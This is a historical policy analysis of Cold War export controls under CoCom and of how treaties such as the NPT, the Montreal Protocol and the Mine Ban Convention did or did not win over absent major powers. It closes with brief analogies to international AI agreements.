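The agreement's effect is hard to separate from the general decline in Swiss trade with the East. Over the next year, Swiss companies used only half of the 8.4 million francs they were allowed for List I goods, and 9.7 million of the 65 million allowed for List II. In the Eloranta and Ojala collection, Klaus Ammann attributes the decline mostly to the communist countries' economic systems and better opportunities in the West. Jensen-Eriksen also thinks the agreement had little effect on total trade, but notes that machine exports suffered. Switzerland ended the agreement in September 1954, after CoCom shortened its lists, but kept some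 restrictions.

### Looser terms for Austria, Finland and Ireland

The United States asked less of Austria and Finland because Moscow could punish them. Soviet troops occupied part of Austria until 1955. Finland bordered the Soviet Union and had to send it war reparations until 1952. Strict controls could also have damaged both economies and strengthened their communist parties.

CoCom members therefore let the two countries buy what they needed for ordinary peacetime use, but watched for goods that might be sent further east. American screening committees in Vienna and Helsinki checked shipments, with secret help from local officials. Finland blocked re-exports of Western goods but refused to stop selling Finnish copper and tankers to the Soviet Union. CoCom later took many of Finland's exports off its control lists, which largely ended the dispute.

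Ireland traded so little with communist countries that it would lose almost nothing by taking a strict line on the embargo. Irish politicians could use the embargo to show that they opposed communism even though Ireland had stayed out of NATO.

### Why the neutrals complied

Jensen-Eriksen gives two reasons why the neutral countries cooperated. They depended on American goods and expected the United States to retaliate if they refused. Many of their officials and business leaders also feared the Soviet Union. A British diplomat thought the Swiss sincerely did not want to help the Russians, and Finnish industrialists wanted to show that they belonged to the West.

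Sweden and Switzerland had both offered partial controls earlier, but they accepted the stricter terms of mid-1951 only after the United States had begun to withhold supplies. This timing suggests that fear of the Soviet Union alone was not enough to persuade them. Shared fears probably did make the concessions easier to accept, and secrecy limited the political damage at home.

The neutrals also weakened their position by negotiating separately. Small CoCom members could combine to resist American proposals and veto new rules, while Sweden and Switzerland had to keep proving they could be trusted. Denmark, a member, kept a fairly independent trade policy. Poland even bought ball bearings from NATO countries after Sweden had refused to sell them. But staying outside had advantages, since the neutrals' controls were generally looser than the members'. At the end of the 1950s, the neutrals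 still supplied nearly 40% of non-communist exports to communist Europe.

CoCom therefore got outsiders to follow much of its policy without making them members. This is good evidence that a closed coalition can control leakage when it holds supplies that outsiders need. But it doesn't show that the same pressure can persuade a rival to join, because CoCom existed to slow the growth of Soviet military power and never tried to recruit the Soviet Union.

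Yugoslavia came closest to changing sides, though it never joined CoCom. After its communist government broke with Stalin in 1948, CoCom members treated it like Austria and Finland, and in 1951 the United States, Britain and France lifted most of their restrictions. Easing the embargo could thus reward a country for leaving the Soviet bloc, but Yugoslavia had left because of its quarrel with Stalin.

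### Britain breaks ranks over China

The United States had more difficulty holding its own allies to a stricter embargo on China. After Chinese troops entered the Korean War in 1950, it banned all exports to China but still allowed some trade with the Soviet Union. A 1953 policy paper that the State Department later published justified this difference by calling China "a military aggressor".

In November 1952, CoCom's members set up a China Committee, or ChinCom, to run a longer list of controls on China. Its permanent members were the United States, Britain, France, Canada and Japan. The gap between ChinCom's controls and CoCom's became known as the China differential.

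The differential was hard to defend after the Korean armistice of 1953. China could get some of the forbidden goods through eastern Europe, where the controls were looser. Japan complained that this gave European exporters an advantage, especially after CoCom shortened its Soviet list in 1954. Japan was too far from eastern Europe to gain much from trade there, and China was its natural market. In 1955, the CFEP Drafting Group predicted that the other members would push to relax the China controls as soon as tensions in Asia eased.

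Britain wanted to revive its trade with China and could not get the United States to agree to end the differential. On 30 May 1957, it announced that it would apply the same controls to China as to the Soviet Union. Other members soon followed, and ChinCom stopped working as a separate committee.

The unanimity rule had let the United States block a change inside ChinCom, but without a treaty the United States could not stop Britain from acting alone. Britain was also harder to punish than Sweden or Switzerland, because the United States needed it as a military ally. President Dwight Eisenhower had little enthusiasm for a fight over trade, and later told his advisers he thought most of the controls on the Soviet bloc were silly. The United States kept its own ban on trade with China until 1971.

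## Did CoCom weaken the countries it was aimed at?

CoCom could not have kept the Soviet Union from becoming a major military power. The Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb before the embargo began, and it threatened NATO for the next four decades. A more realistic aim was to delay new Soviet weapons or make them more expensive. *Technology and East-West Trade* (1979), a report to Congress by the Office of Technology Assessment, described this as the middle position in the American debate. People who held it thought a communist country could eventually get any technology it wanted badly enough, so the controls were working if they made it wait or pay more.

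An embargo also costs the countries that impose it. Thomas Schelling wrote in 1958 that export controls should weaken an enemy's military enough to justify that cost, as Merton recalls in *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*.

### How long was the delay?

Nobody can observe how the Soviet military would have developed without the embargo. The West would probably have stayed ahead anyway, because its companies invented new technology and spread it faster.

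Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, report two fairly favourable assessments of the embargo's effectiveness. In a 1981 study of Soviet trade and technology, Philip Hanson concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military power because it helped to delay progress. In 1978, Maurice Mountain estimated that export controls had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years in electronics, though how much of that lead they caused is unknown. Mountain directed the Pentagon's work on export controls, so he was judging a policy he had helped to run.

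The CIA was more doubtful. Noren, in *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy*, describes the agency as "consistently bearish" about Western embargoes, because other countries were reluctant to join them and the Soviet bloc could adjust. In 1961, its analysts estimated that an embargo by NATO and Japan could deny the communist countries about $4 billion of goods, but that most of the effect would come in the first six months. But many of these doubts concerned broad embargoes, and a country can replace ordinary goods more easily than the specialised machines CoCom tried to withhold.

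In 1986 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union was eight to nine years behind in advanced integrated circuits, and might have been 18 to 19 years behind without Western help, most of which it had obtained illegally. If the estimate is right, Western equipment saved the Soviets about ten years. A tighter embargo could therefore have set them back a long way, but CoCom had let a lot through. According to Merton, the CIA thought export controls were only "possibly" a reason for the remaining gap, and blamed Soviet production and management more.

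Using KGB documents supplied by a Soviet source code-named Farewell, the Pentagon calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. This is hard to reconcile with Mountain's estimate of two to five years in 1978, unless he was measuring something broader than chips.

OTA had reached a similar conclusion in 1979. Most observers agreed that Western technology had helped the Soviet military but disagreed on how much, partly because American policy had never specified what military advantage the controls were supposed to preserve.

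In 1962, for example, the United States tried to stop its allies from selling the Soviet Union large steel pipe for an oil pipeline to eastern Europe. It sought the embargo through NATO because it knew Britain would not agree in CoCom. West Germany made its companies cancel their contracts, but Britain, Italy and Japan kept selling. According to *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, the embargo delayed the pipeline by only a year and led the Soviet Union to expand its own pipe production.

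### Ways round the embargo

The Soviet Union could get some embargoed goods legally, because CoCom approved most requests for exceptions. The figures in *Multilateral Export Control Policy* cover sales to all the communist countries:

| Year | Requests | Approved | Refused | Withdrawn or pending | Value approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1,380 | 1,243 | 12 | 125 | $119 million |
| 1975 | 1,798 | 1,646 | 22 | 130 | $185 million |
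| 1976 | 1,057 | 884 | 36 | 137 | $162 million |
| 1977 | 1,087 | 836 | 31 | 220 | $214 million |

In 1967 the approved sales were worth only $11 million. In 1977 computers made up 63% of the value of approved sales. The United States objected in 30 of that year's 31 refusals.

The low refusal rate makes CoCom look more permissive than it was. In 1976 applicants withdrew 36 requests worth $187 million, more than the value of all 884 that CoCom approved. Some may have expected a refusal, while others may have lost the sale. Companies that saw no chance of approval probably never applied. Even so, some approvals were damaging. The Nixon administration let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviets machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably helped them improve the guidance of their missiles.

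The Soviet Union stole or smuggled much of what it could not buy openly. In 1963 the KGB set up Directorate T to acquire Western technology. By the early 1980s about a thousand of its agents worked on this worldwide, according to Lind and Mastanduno, including about 60 at the Soviet consulate near Silicon Valley and 100 at the embassy in Tokyo. The CIA's deputy director said in 1982 that about 75% of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands had come from intelligence operations.

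Much of the smuggling went through companies that posed as ordinary buyers and sent the goods east. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Moscow's Technology Parasites* quotes CIA director William Casey as saying that American intelligence had identified some 300 such firms operating from more than 30 countries. According to The Insider, about a hundred of them were in Austria, one of the neutral countries that CoCom had treated leniently in the 1950s. Shipments labelled for Yugoslavia went to East Germany, Poland or the Soviet Union instead. Austria tightened its controls after American pressure, but gaps remained.

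CoCom itself could do little about any of this. It had a permanent staff of about a dozen and an annual budget of roughly $500,000, according to Wrubel's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (1989). Punishing violators was up to each member's own courts. Galeev and Sastry write in *The Cold War History of Export Controls* that, of CoCom's 17 eventual members, only the United States controlled what happened to its goods after a foreign buyer resold them.

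### Toshiba and Kongsberg

The best-known violation involved submarine propellers. A smoother propeller makes less noise, so the submarine is harder for enemy ships to track. The Soviet Union wanted computer-controlled milling machines that could cut such propellers, but no CoCom member could legally sell them.

In 1980 the Soviets approached Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company 50.8% owned by Toshiba Corporation. The buyer was Tekmashimport, a Soviet trade organisation that King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg Case* links to the KGB. Toshiba Machine had turned down earlier Soviet requests, but changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling similar equipment in breach of CoCom rules. The contract was worth about $17 million. Tech Monitor reported that, at Soviet insistence, the computer controls came from Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, an arms maker owned by the Norwegian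 state.

The sales began in 1981, and both companies misled their governments to get licences. Japan's trade ministry recorded the machines as older models that CoCom did not restrict, while Norway's trade ministry listed the controls as spare parts for a civilian plant. The suppliers kept updating the software in the Soviet Union until 1984. The machines ended up at a shipyard in Leningrad.

American intelligence learned of the sales in the first half of 1986, according to *The Toshiba Case* (1990), an account by an unnamed CIA officer. Japan denied the allegation, then denied it again in December, relying on information from Toshiba. The United States presented its evidence at a CoCom meeting in Paris in January 1987. Norway soon opened a serious investigation and admitted the violation. Japan kept denying it until the middle of the year, by which time American newspapers had the story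 and Congress was considering sanctions.

Toshiba Corporation hired lawyers to investigate its subsidiary, Toshiba Machine. They found that the subsidiary's top managers had knowingly authorised the sales, The Christian Science Monitor reported. Their report also described disguised machines, silenced whistle-blowers and burned records, according to Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise*.

In August 1987 the CIA told American officials it had strong but inconclusive evidence that Toshiba Machine's parent, Toshiba Corporation, had itself been sending microelectronic technology to eastern Europe since at least 1979. The Japanese government denied this, and the Reagan administration, which wanted Japan's help in improving CoCom, opposed sanctions. The CIA officer recalls that officials in both governments complained about the agency's analysis, while members of Congress used it to argue for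 punishment. In August 1988 Congress passed a trade act that banned imports from Toshiba Machine and barred its parent from American government contracts, both for three years.

The damage to Western security is uncertain. Lind and Mastanduno write that NATO's sensors could not track submarines fitted with the new propellers. An estimate of $30 billion circulated in Washington, but Merton points out that it rested mainly on the claim that the United States would have to replace all its nuclear submarines.

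Toshiba and Kongsberg were far from the only offenders. Norwegian police found that over ten years French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controls, many of which went to military plants, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*. Galeev and Sastry attribute the unusually harsh American response partly to fear of competition from Japan's technology companies. The scandal led Japan to revise its export controls, so pressure improved enforcement there, but only after the Soviets had the machines.

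### Longer lists and angrier allies

Lind and Mastanduno draw three lessons from CoCom: control lists tend to grow, the target finds ways to get the technology, and the allies quarrel. The smuggling and the exceptions support the second lesson well, but the evidence for the other two lessons is more mixed.

They argue that control lists grow because a country's civilian and military technology are hard to separate. In the late 1970s the Pentagon moved from controlling products towards controlling the knowledge needed to make them, and drew up a list of 15 broad fields that included software and sensors. Presidents also used export controls to punish the Soviet Union for unrelated acts, such as putting the dissident Anatoly Shcharansky on trial. Politicians had their own reasons to demand more controls. When Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in 1979 in trucks from a factory with Western equipment,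 officials who had allowed the equipment sales looked careless.

These are good examples of American controls expanding, but CoCom's own embargo list mostly shrank, from a Korean War peak of 285 items to 149 in March 1976. The number of items is a crude measure, because one item can cover a single machine or a whole class of them, and the figures stop before the tensions of the 1980s. Still, the decline suggests that the allies' vetoes restrained the United States. Lind and Mastanduno themselves think CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when its members had settled on a narrow list.

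The allies quarrelled partly because they suspected the United States of using security rules to help its own companies. In July 1978 President Jimmy Carter refused to let Sperry-Univac sell a computer to the Soviet news agency Tass, then reversed the decision the following April. A French firm got the contract, but European officials still complained that American policy was unpredictable.

The worst dispute concerned a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to western Europe. In June 1982, six months after Poland's communist government declared martial law, President Ronald Reagan extended American sanctions to equipment made by American companies' European subsidiaries and licensees. According to Noren, CIA analysts had already told officials the Soviet Union could deliver the gas anyway. European governments told their companies to ignore the ban. The British prime minister, Margaret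 Thatcher, said, "We have been deeply wounded by a friend." Reagan lifted the sanctions that November.

These were American sanctions that went beyond CoCom's agreed lists. The dispute is therefore better evidence of what happens when the strongest member acts alone than of how the common embargo worked, which lasted another 12 years. Mastanduno still thinks such controls are worth the effort if governments keep the lists short. But he said on the Texas National Security Review podcast *Cold War Lessons for Export Controls Against China* that at best they make "a modest contribution" to staying ahead.

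### Was the Soviet economy the real obstacle?

Lind and Mastanduno argue that the Soviet Union got much of the technology it needed and fell behind mainly because it could not use it well. Factory managers had no competitors to force them to change, and installing a new process could make them miss their production quotas. Some depended so heavily on foreign suppliers that they made British exporters of chemical equipment rewrite an instruction to open a valve to specify both hands and three anticlockwise turns.

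Other evidence supports this. Merton recounts that a 1975 survey found 85% of Soviet design offices were still copying drawings by hand, years after Xerox had sold the country 4,000 photocopiers. Organisations also competed for smuggled goods, so a truck factory, a weapons plant, the state tourism company and the Soviet Olympic Committee might all pursue the same IBM computer. The strongest evidence comes from OTA, which found that in most of the industries that had imported a lot of Western technology, the gap with the West had not narrowed much in 15 years. These imports were legal, so the embargo can't explain the failure to catch up.

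But this argument is weaker for the armed forces, which were CoCom's real concern. Military industry got money, equipment and the best engineers first, and a few machines could help it even if they never spread to the rest of the economy. Microelectronics is the clearest example. The CIA's analysts thought the Western equipment already in the country could supply about a third of the critical equipment for all areas of chip production, and that Western help had greatly improved the quality and quantity of output. The propeller machines also went directly to a shipyard that could use them.

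The embargo may also have made it harder for the Soviets to absorb the technology they did obtain. A company that buys a machine openly usually gets training, spare parts and repairs, and can order more, while a smuggler may deliver one machine with no manual. The weakness of the Soviet economy would in turn have made the embargo more effective, because Soviet factories could not easily make substitutes for what CoCom kept out. On this view, the embargo and the planned economy each increased the harm done by the other, so it makes little sense to ask which one held the Soviets back.

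Soviet behaviour supports this case too. Merton considers the Soviet Union's hard lobbying against the controls perhaps the strongest indirect evidence that they worked. Soviet leaders would hardly have kept a thousand agents searching for Western technology if they had thought it useless. But these efforts show only that they wanted the technology, and they may have overestimated how much it would help them.

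Galeev and Sastry say that CoCom "worked" but later call its results mixed, which fits the evidence better. CoCom probably delayed Soviet military electronics, perhaps by several years, and made the Soviets spend heavily to catch up. But Soviet planning did more than the embargo to hold back the wider economy. A target with more capable companies would have gained more from the technology that leaked through the embargo.

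### The Wassenaar Arrangement

CoCom lost its purpose when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and its members closed it in 1994. Two years later, many of them helped found the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional weapons as well as goods with both civilian and military uses. Russia and other former Soviet bloc countries joined, and India and South Africa now belong too.

The embargo did little to bring Russia into the Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's successor. Russia joined only after its political system had changed, and it did not have to accept CoCom's rules. Wassenaar names no target countries, although in the 1990s most members were worried about states such as Iran and North Korea. Members keep a common list of sensitive goods and tell one another about their exports, but each government decides whether to license a sale. For example, extreme ultraviolet lithography machines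 are on the list, but no member has to refuse them to any particular country.

This arrangement suited a period without serious rivalry between great powers. As relations with the West worsened, Russia obstructed updates to the control lists and kept selling sensitive goods to unstable places, according to Lind and Mastanduno. It also used the information members shared to gather intelligence. An outdated list seriously weakens a body that controls technology, because new products fall outside it.

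Members of CoCom had vetoes, as members of Wassenaar do, but they were arguing about how far to restrict the Soviet Union, which had no vote. Russia is a member of Wassenaar, so it can block controls that other members would now like to use against it. Wassenaar's founders could have let a majority change the control lists, but Russia would then have had good reason to fear that the Western members would outvote it.

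When Wassenaar's members included Russia, they gave up much of their ability to act together against it. This mattered little in 1996, when few of them expected to need that ability. A closed group keeps it but has less to offer a rival that might be willing to cooperate. China is not a member of Wassenaar, and the members have never agreed to treat it as a target. The United States therefore worked outside Wassenaar when it wanted to restrict China's access to advanced chips, using its own laws and separate deals with the countries that supply chipmaking equipment.

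## Did other regimes win over the major powers missing at their founding?

Russia joined the Wassenaar Arrangement only after political change at home. The history of six other regimes helps show whether that is typical. These regimes are a biased sample, because historians write about famous treaties and rarely about plans that failed before anyone signed them. The regimes also had different aims, from preventing war to protecting the ozone layer.

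| Regime | Large states missing | What it took to start | What outsiders lost | Did they join later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| League of Nations (1920) | United States, Germany, Soviet Union | Germany and three of the five main Allied powers | Almost nothing | Germany in 1926 and the Soviet Union in 1934, but never the United States |
| Intelsat (1964) | Soviet Union, China | A deal between the United States and its allies | A share in the first global satellite network | China in 1977, Moscow around the end of the Cold War |
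| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1970) | France, China | Three named nuclear powers and 40 other states | Little, for states that already had the bomb | Both in 1992 |
| Montreal Protocol (1989) | China, India | 11 ratifications covering two-thirds of consumption | Trade in the controlled chemicals and some products | China in 1991, India in 1992 |
| Test Ban Treaty (signed 1996) | United States, China, India and others | All 44 named states | Little | It has never taken effect |
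| Mine Ban Convention (1999) | United States, China, Russia, India | Any 40 states | Reputation | No |

### The League without the United States

The League of Nations began work in January 1920, two months after the US Senate first voted against membership. Its covenant was part of the Treaty of Versailles, which took effect once Germany and three of the five main Allied powers had ratified it. The United States was one of the five, so the treaty could take effect without US ratification.

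The United States lost almost nothing by staying out of the League. Its companies traded with League members as before, and its officials attended League conferences on subjects that interested them. In 1934 it even joined the International Labour Organization, which was tied to the League, without joining the League.

American absence weakened the League of Nations' main penalty, a joint trade ban on any member that went to war in breach of the covenant. After Italy invaded Ethiopia in October 1935, members stopped selling it arms, lending it money and buying its goods, but they kept selling it oil, partly because American companies could have replaced whatever they withheld. Britain and France also feared pushing Mussolini towards Hitler, so the League might not have embargoed oil even if the United States had been a member.

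The League did attract two other large outsiders. Germany joined in 1926 with a permanent seat on the League's Council, and the Soviet Union joined in 1934, when it had begun to fear Germany. By the end of 1939, Hitler had withdrawn Germany and the League had expelled the Soviet Union for invading Finland.

### France and China join the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and states that have them promise not to help others get them. The United States and the Soviet Union, the two states that could most easily have wrecked the treaty, introduced identical drafts in 1967. According to the Arms Control Association's *Timeline of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT)*, the treaty needed ratification by both of them, Britain and 40 other states, and it took effect in March 1970 with 46 members. France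 and China refused to sign.

China called the Non-Proliferation Treaty discriminatory. France explained why it had stayed out when it asked its parliament to approve membership, in the Sénat's *Projet de loi autorisant l'adhésion au Traité sur la non-prolifération* (1992). It had not sat on the committee that negotiated the text, and it had thought that the answer to the nuclear threat was détente and real disarmament. But it had promised in 1968 to behave exactly as members did, and in 1978 it accepted the export rules of the main nuclear suppliers. The Los Angeles Times' *After 2 Decades, France to Sign Nuclear Weapons Pact* (1991) reported that France had honoured the treaty's conditions since at least 1976.

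France gave up very little by joining. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear bomb before 1 January 1967. France had done so in 1960 and China in 1964, so both could join and keep their arsenals. The French government assured parliament that membership would bring no extra constraints or inspections, and that France would go on testing its weapons.

President François Mitterrand announced the decision in June 1991. The end of the Cold War had weakened the French case for standing apart, and the Gulf War had made governments more worried about the spread of nuclear weapons. The treaty's wide membership also put some pressure on Paris. *Pages 135-146 from FCO 177-95* (2023), a summary of British diplomatic papers, notes concern about France's isolation within the European Community, whose members were trying to form a common foreign policy. The French government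 had still considered delaying the decision until 1994.

France's announcement left China as the only recognised nuclear power outside the treaty. In August, Premier Li Peng told the visiting Japanese prime minister, Toshiki Kaifu, that China would sign "in principle", according to the Los Angeles Times' *China Agrees to Sign Global Nuclear Treaty*. Kaifu was the first head of government from a major industrial democracy to visit Beijing since the army crushed the Tiananmen protests in 1989. An American under-secretary of state had gone there in June largely to ask China to sign. Gill and Medeiros, in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, connect the decision to China's wider diplomatic effort to repair its image after Tiananmen.

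The terms were much harder for India, Israel and Pakistan, which have never joined. None had tested a bomb by the 1967 cut-off, so they could join only by giving up their nuclear weapons. India tested its first device in 1974 and then lost access to most foreign nuclear technology. But in 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports, agreed to allow trade with India anyway. A regime's members may eventually stop punishing a large holdout they want as a customer or partner.

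### The test ban that needs 44 states

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would prohibit all nuclear explosions. It cannot take effect until all 44 of the states it lists have ratified it. These states took part in the negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. India, one of the 44, blocked agreement at the negotiating conference in Geneva, so supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3.

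The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot enter into force until 44 listed states ratify it, and it still has not done so. The United States and China signed but never ratified it, and India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed. Russia revoked its 2000 ratification in 2023. The list protected each nuclear power from being bound while a rival stayed free, but it also gave all 44 states a veto. The NPT's drafters had required ratification by only three named states, all of which wanted that treaty.

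Even so, the negotiations helped stop China's tests. By early 1996 the other four recognised nuclear powers had stopped testing. Gill and Medeiros describe how Japan suspended grant aid to China after a test in May 1995, and how Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan protested about the tests near their borders. China last tested in July 1996 and signed the treaty that September, against the wishes of many of its weapons scientists. Japan agreed to restore the grants in March 1997.

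This is the best example here of outside pressure affecting a major power's most important weapons. Gill and Medeiros call it the first time China had agreed in a multilateral treaty to cap its own weapons capabilities under verifiable conditions. However, China took part in the talks and had already tested more than 40 devices. It was also the last of the five to stop testing, so its example provides little evidence about whether a coalition can persuade a major power to stop while its rivals carry on.

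Between the Indian and Pakistani tests of 1998 and the end of 2025, only North Korea exploded a nuclear device. A preparatory commission runs most of the monitoring stations planned under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, and the network detected all six North Korean tests. So a treaty that has not taken effect can still support a norm and a working technical body. But its members cannot demand an on-site inspection until it takes effect, which requires ratification by 44 specific states.

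### Trade bans and money in the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol has the clearest record of bringing in missing powers. It limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) could take effect only after ratification by at least 11 parties that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of these chemicals. Without the consumption requirement, 11 minor users could have brought it into force.

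Pfluger (2010) reports in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* that industrial countries used 88% of CFCs, so they could meet the protocol's threshold for taking effect without any developing country. It took effect in January 1989 without China and India. Neither used much yet, but by that year China had 12 CFC factories and India had four. Pfluger cites a projection that growth in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil would double world CFC production from its 1986 level, even if all four kept to the original rules for developing countries.

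The members restricted trade with non-members in stages. They had to stop importing the main chemicals from them in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. They also drew up a list of products containing the chemicals, which they would no longer import from non-members. A non-member was exempt from these bans if it showed that it already met the treaty's limits, so the bans penalised states for using the chemicals rather than for refusing to join.

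In *The Chinese Government's Role in Implementing Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, Zhao and Ortolano use interviews with officials to reconstruct the Chinese government's internal debate over joining the treaty. The chemical ministry feared that new factories would close, and the State Planning Commission thought China lacked the money and technology to switch from CFCs. The Ministry of Light Industry favoured joining because it supervised refrigerator makers, which could not sell refrigerators containing CFCs to member countries while China stayed out. The ministries eventually agreed that China would not sign until the treaty guaranteed financial and technical help.

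China proposed an international fund in 1989 and lobbied for it together with India. They argued that rich countries had caused most of the damage and should pay to repair it. In June 1990, members meeting in London created a fund to cover developing countries' agreed extra costs of switching to other chemicals. They set its first three-year budget at $160 million, with up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China ratified a year later.

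India was more reluctant. Pfluger writes that two-thirds of the businesses using the chemicals there were small or informal, and the government did not know how to find them all. Officials also feared that India would depend on substitutes that only foreign companies could make. India joined in 1992, after the London meeting had also required members to transfer substitute technology on fair terms.

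Money probably mattered more than the trade bans. The treaty had included the bans since 1987, but China and India refused to join until the fund existed. Zhao and Ortolano call the fund a driving force behind China's ratification. But the bans gave one Chinese ministry a strong argument against the others, and the bans became more costly to China as more of its customers joined. Without the bans, China and India might have held out for more money.

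The bargain also had to be affordable. Companies were developing substitutes for CFCs, and a few hundred million dollars was a small sum for the industrial countries. Pfluger doubts that treaties on other problems can copy the model without similarly practical payments backed by a threat of sanctions.

Even after joining the Montreal Protocol, China had not ratified any of its later amendments by 2003, mainly because Chinese farmers relied on the pesticide methyl bromide, which had no proven replacement. China wanted foreign money to test alternatives before deciding whether to ratify, but it could not get most of that money until it ratified.

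### The mine ban and states outside it

The Mine Ban Convention of 1997 outlaws antipersonnel landmines, which explode when a person steps on them or comes close. It needed ratification by any 40 countries to take effect, and did so in March 1999. According to *Authority in the Breach*, the convention's supporters assumed that a strict treaty with fewer members would spread a global norm better than a weak one with more. The United States took an active part in the negotiations but refused to join, arguing that it needed mines in Korea. China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel and Iran also stayed out. Members impose no trade penalties on countries outside the treaty, so those countries risk little more than criticism.

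Many states outside the landmine ban treaty still followed much of it. Landmine Monitor, the research project of the campaign behind the ban, recorded probable mine use by 15 states in 1999 and by only two, Myanmar and Russia, in 2008–2009, according to figures quoted by Global Issues. Twenty years after the treaty took effect, Landmine Monitor (2019) found that most of the 33 states outside it were keeping its main rules, and that Myanmar was the only state whose forces had laid new mines that year. The political scientist Adam Bower concludes that the ban changed the behaviour of non-members, including the United States. *Norms Without the Great*, a review of Bower's book in E-International Relations, adds that some non-members looked for looser legal rules to use instead.

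The American record gives this claim some support. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) says that the United States produced no new antipersonnel mines and used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002. It transferred none until it supplied Ukraine in 2024. But Mines Action Canada's *New report findings lead Nobel Peace Laureate to call for the defense* describes that shipment as the end of a 32-year U.S. moratorium on exports. The moratorium must therefore date from about 1992, five years before the treaty, so the treaty may have helped keep it in place but cannot have caused it.

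American restraint also depended on who was president. President Donald Trump loosened the rules in 2020, and President Joe Biden tightened them again in 2022, except for Korea. In December 2025, Trump's defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, rescinded Biden's policy and let commanders decide when to use some types of mine that the treaty bans. A treaty's norms can influence a country that never joined for decades, but a new government there can drop them without having to withdraw from the treaty.

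Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 exposed a more serious weakness in the treaty. Landmine Monitor (2022) called it unprecedented for a country outside the treaty to use mines on a member's territory. In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all of which border Russia, gave notice that they would leave. The three Baltic withdrawals took effect on 27 December, according to the mine-clearance charity MAG, and those of Finland and Poland followed in January and February 2026. The treaty does not allow a state to withdraw during a war, so Ukraine tried to suspend it instead, which the other members rejected.

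Some of these states now plan to make mines again. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that Poland intends to buy almost 15 million from its own manufacturers and that Finland plans to begin producing a million in 2028. According to the article, Landmine Monitor's latest findings list Iran, North Korea, Russia and "possibly" the United States among the non-members that have recently used mines. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the highest total since 2020.

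The treaty has kept most of its members. It still has 162, including Lebanon, which joined during a conflict, and Norway, which also borders Russia. But giving up a weapon that an enemy keeps is much more dangerous for a state that expects an attack than for a state at peace. A partial AI agreement could lose members in the same way, starting with those that feel most threatened by the absent power.

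### Intelsat, an American-led club

Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, built and ran the first global network of communications satellites. Its founders were willing to start without the Soviet Union, and the service was valuable without Soviet members. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts its early history and argues for considering a similar organisation for advanced AI.

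The Soviet Union had put the first satellite and the first person into space, but the United States led in communications satellites. American officials wanted a quick success and a network that would spread American influence to developing countries. In 1962, Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to build the network with other nations. Within a month, the government had decided to keep the negotiations out of the United Nations, partly because it feared that the Soviet Union would delay them. It also expected developing countries to insist on one vote per state.

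The United States, western European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed an interim agreement in August 1964. Members put in capital and got satellite service, a return on their investment and access to the technology. Their votes depended on expected use of the system, which the founders estimated from long-distance telephone traffic. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and the rules guaranteed it would keep at least 50.5%. COMSAT managed the system.

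The allies still had some power. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%, which required at least some European support. For some of these decisions, including those on budgets and launches, the extra share fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

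European governments had considered threatening to build a rival system, but knew they lacked the technology. They accepted American control in return for a promise to renegotiate. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every inhabited continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

The renegotiation began that year. Members agreed on a new text in May 1971, and it took effect in February 1973. The new agreement capped the American share of the votes at 40%, moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself by 1979, and made it easier for members to set up regional systems. The United States had expected to lose influence, but by then it had made the early decisions it cared about most, such as choosing high-orbit satellites that could serve poor countries with simple ground stations.

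The Soviet Union launched Intersputnik as a rival to Intelsat in 1971, but it stayed small. The two systems could coexist without endangering each other, and that same year the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to route their emergency hotline through both an Intelsat circuit and a Soviet satellite system. Intelsat is a good precedent for sharing power among allies, and a promise to renegotiate can make unequal terms easier to accept. The precedent applies poorly to AI safety, however, because a rival AI project could cause harm that a rival telephone network could not.

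### What did joining cost the absent powers?

The burden of joining explains these results better than the number of members does. France and China could join the NPT without giving up any warheads, and richer countries paid much of the cost of replacing CFCs in China and India. About 190 states belong to the NPT, but India, Israel and Pakistan still stay out because joining would require them to disarm. None of these partial regimes got an absent major power to give up a military technology that the power considered decisive.

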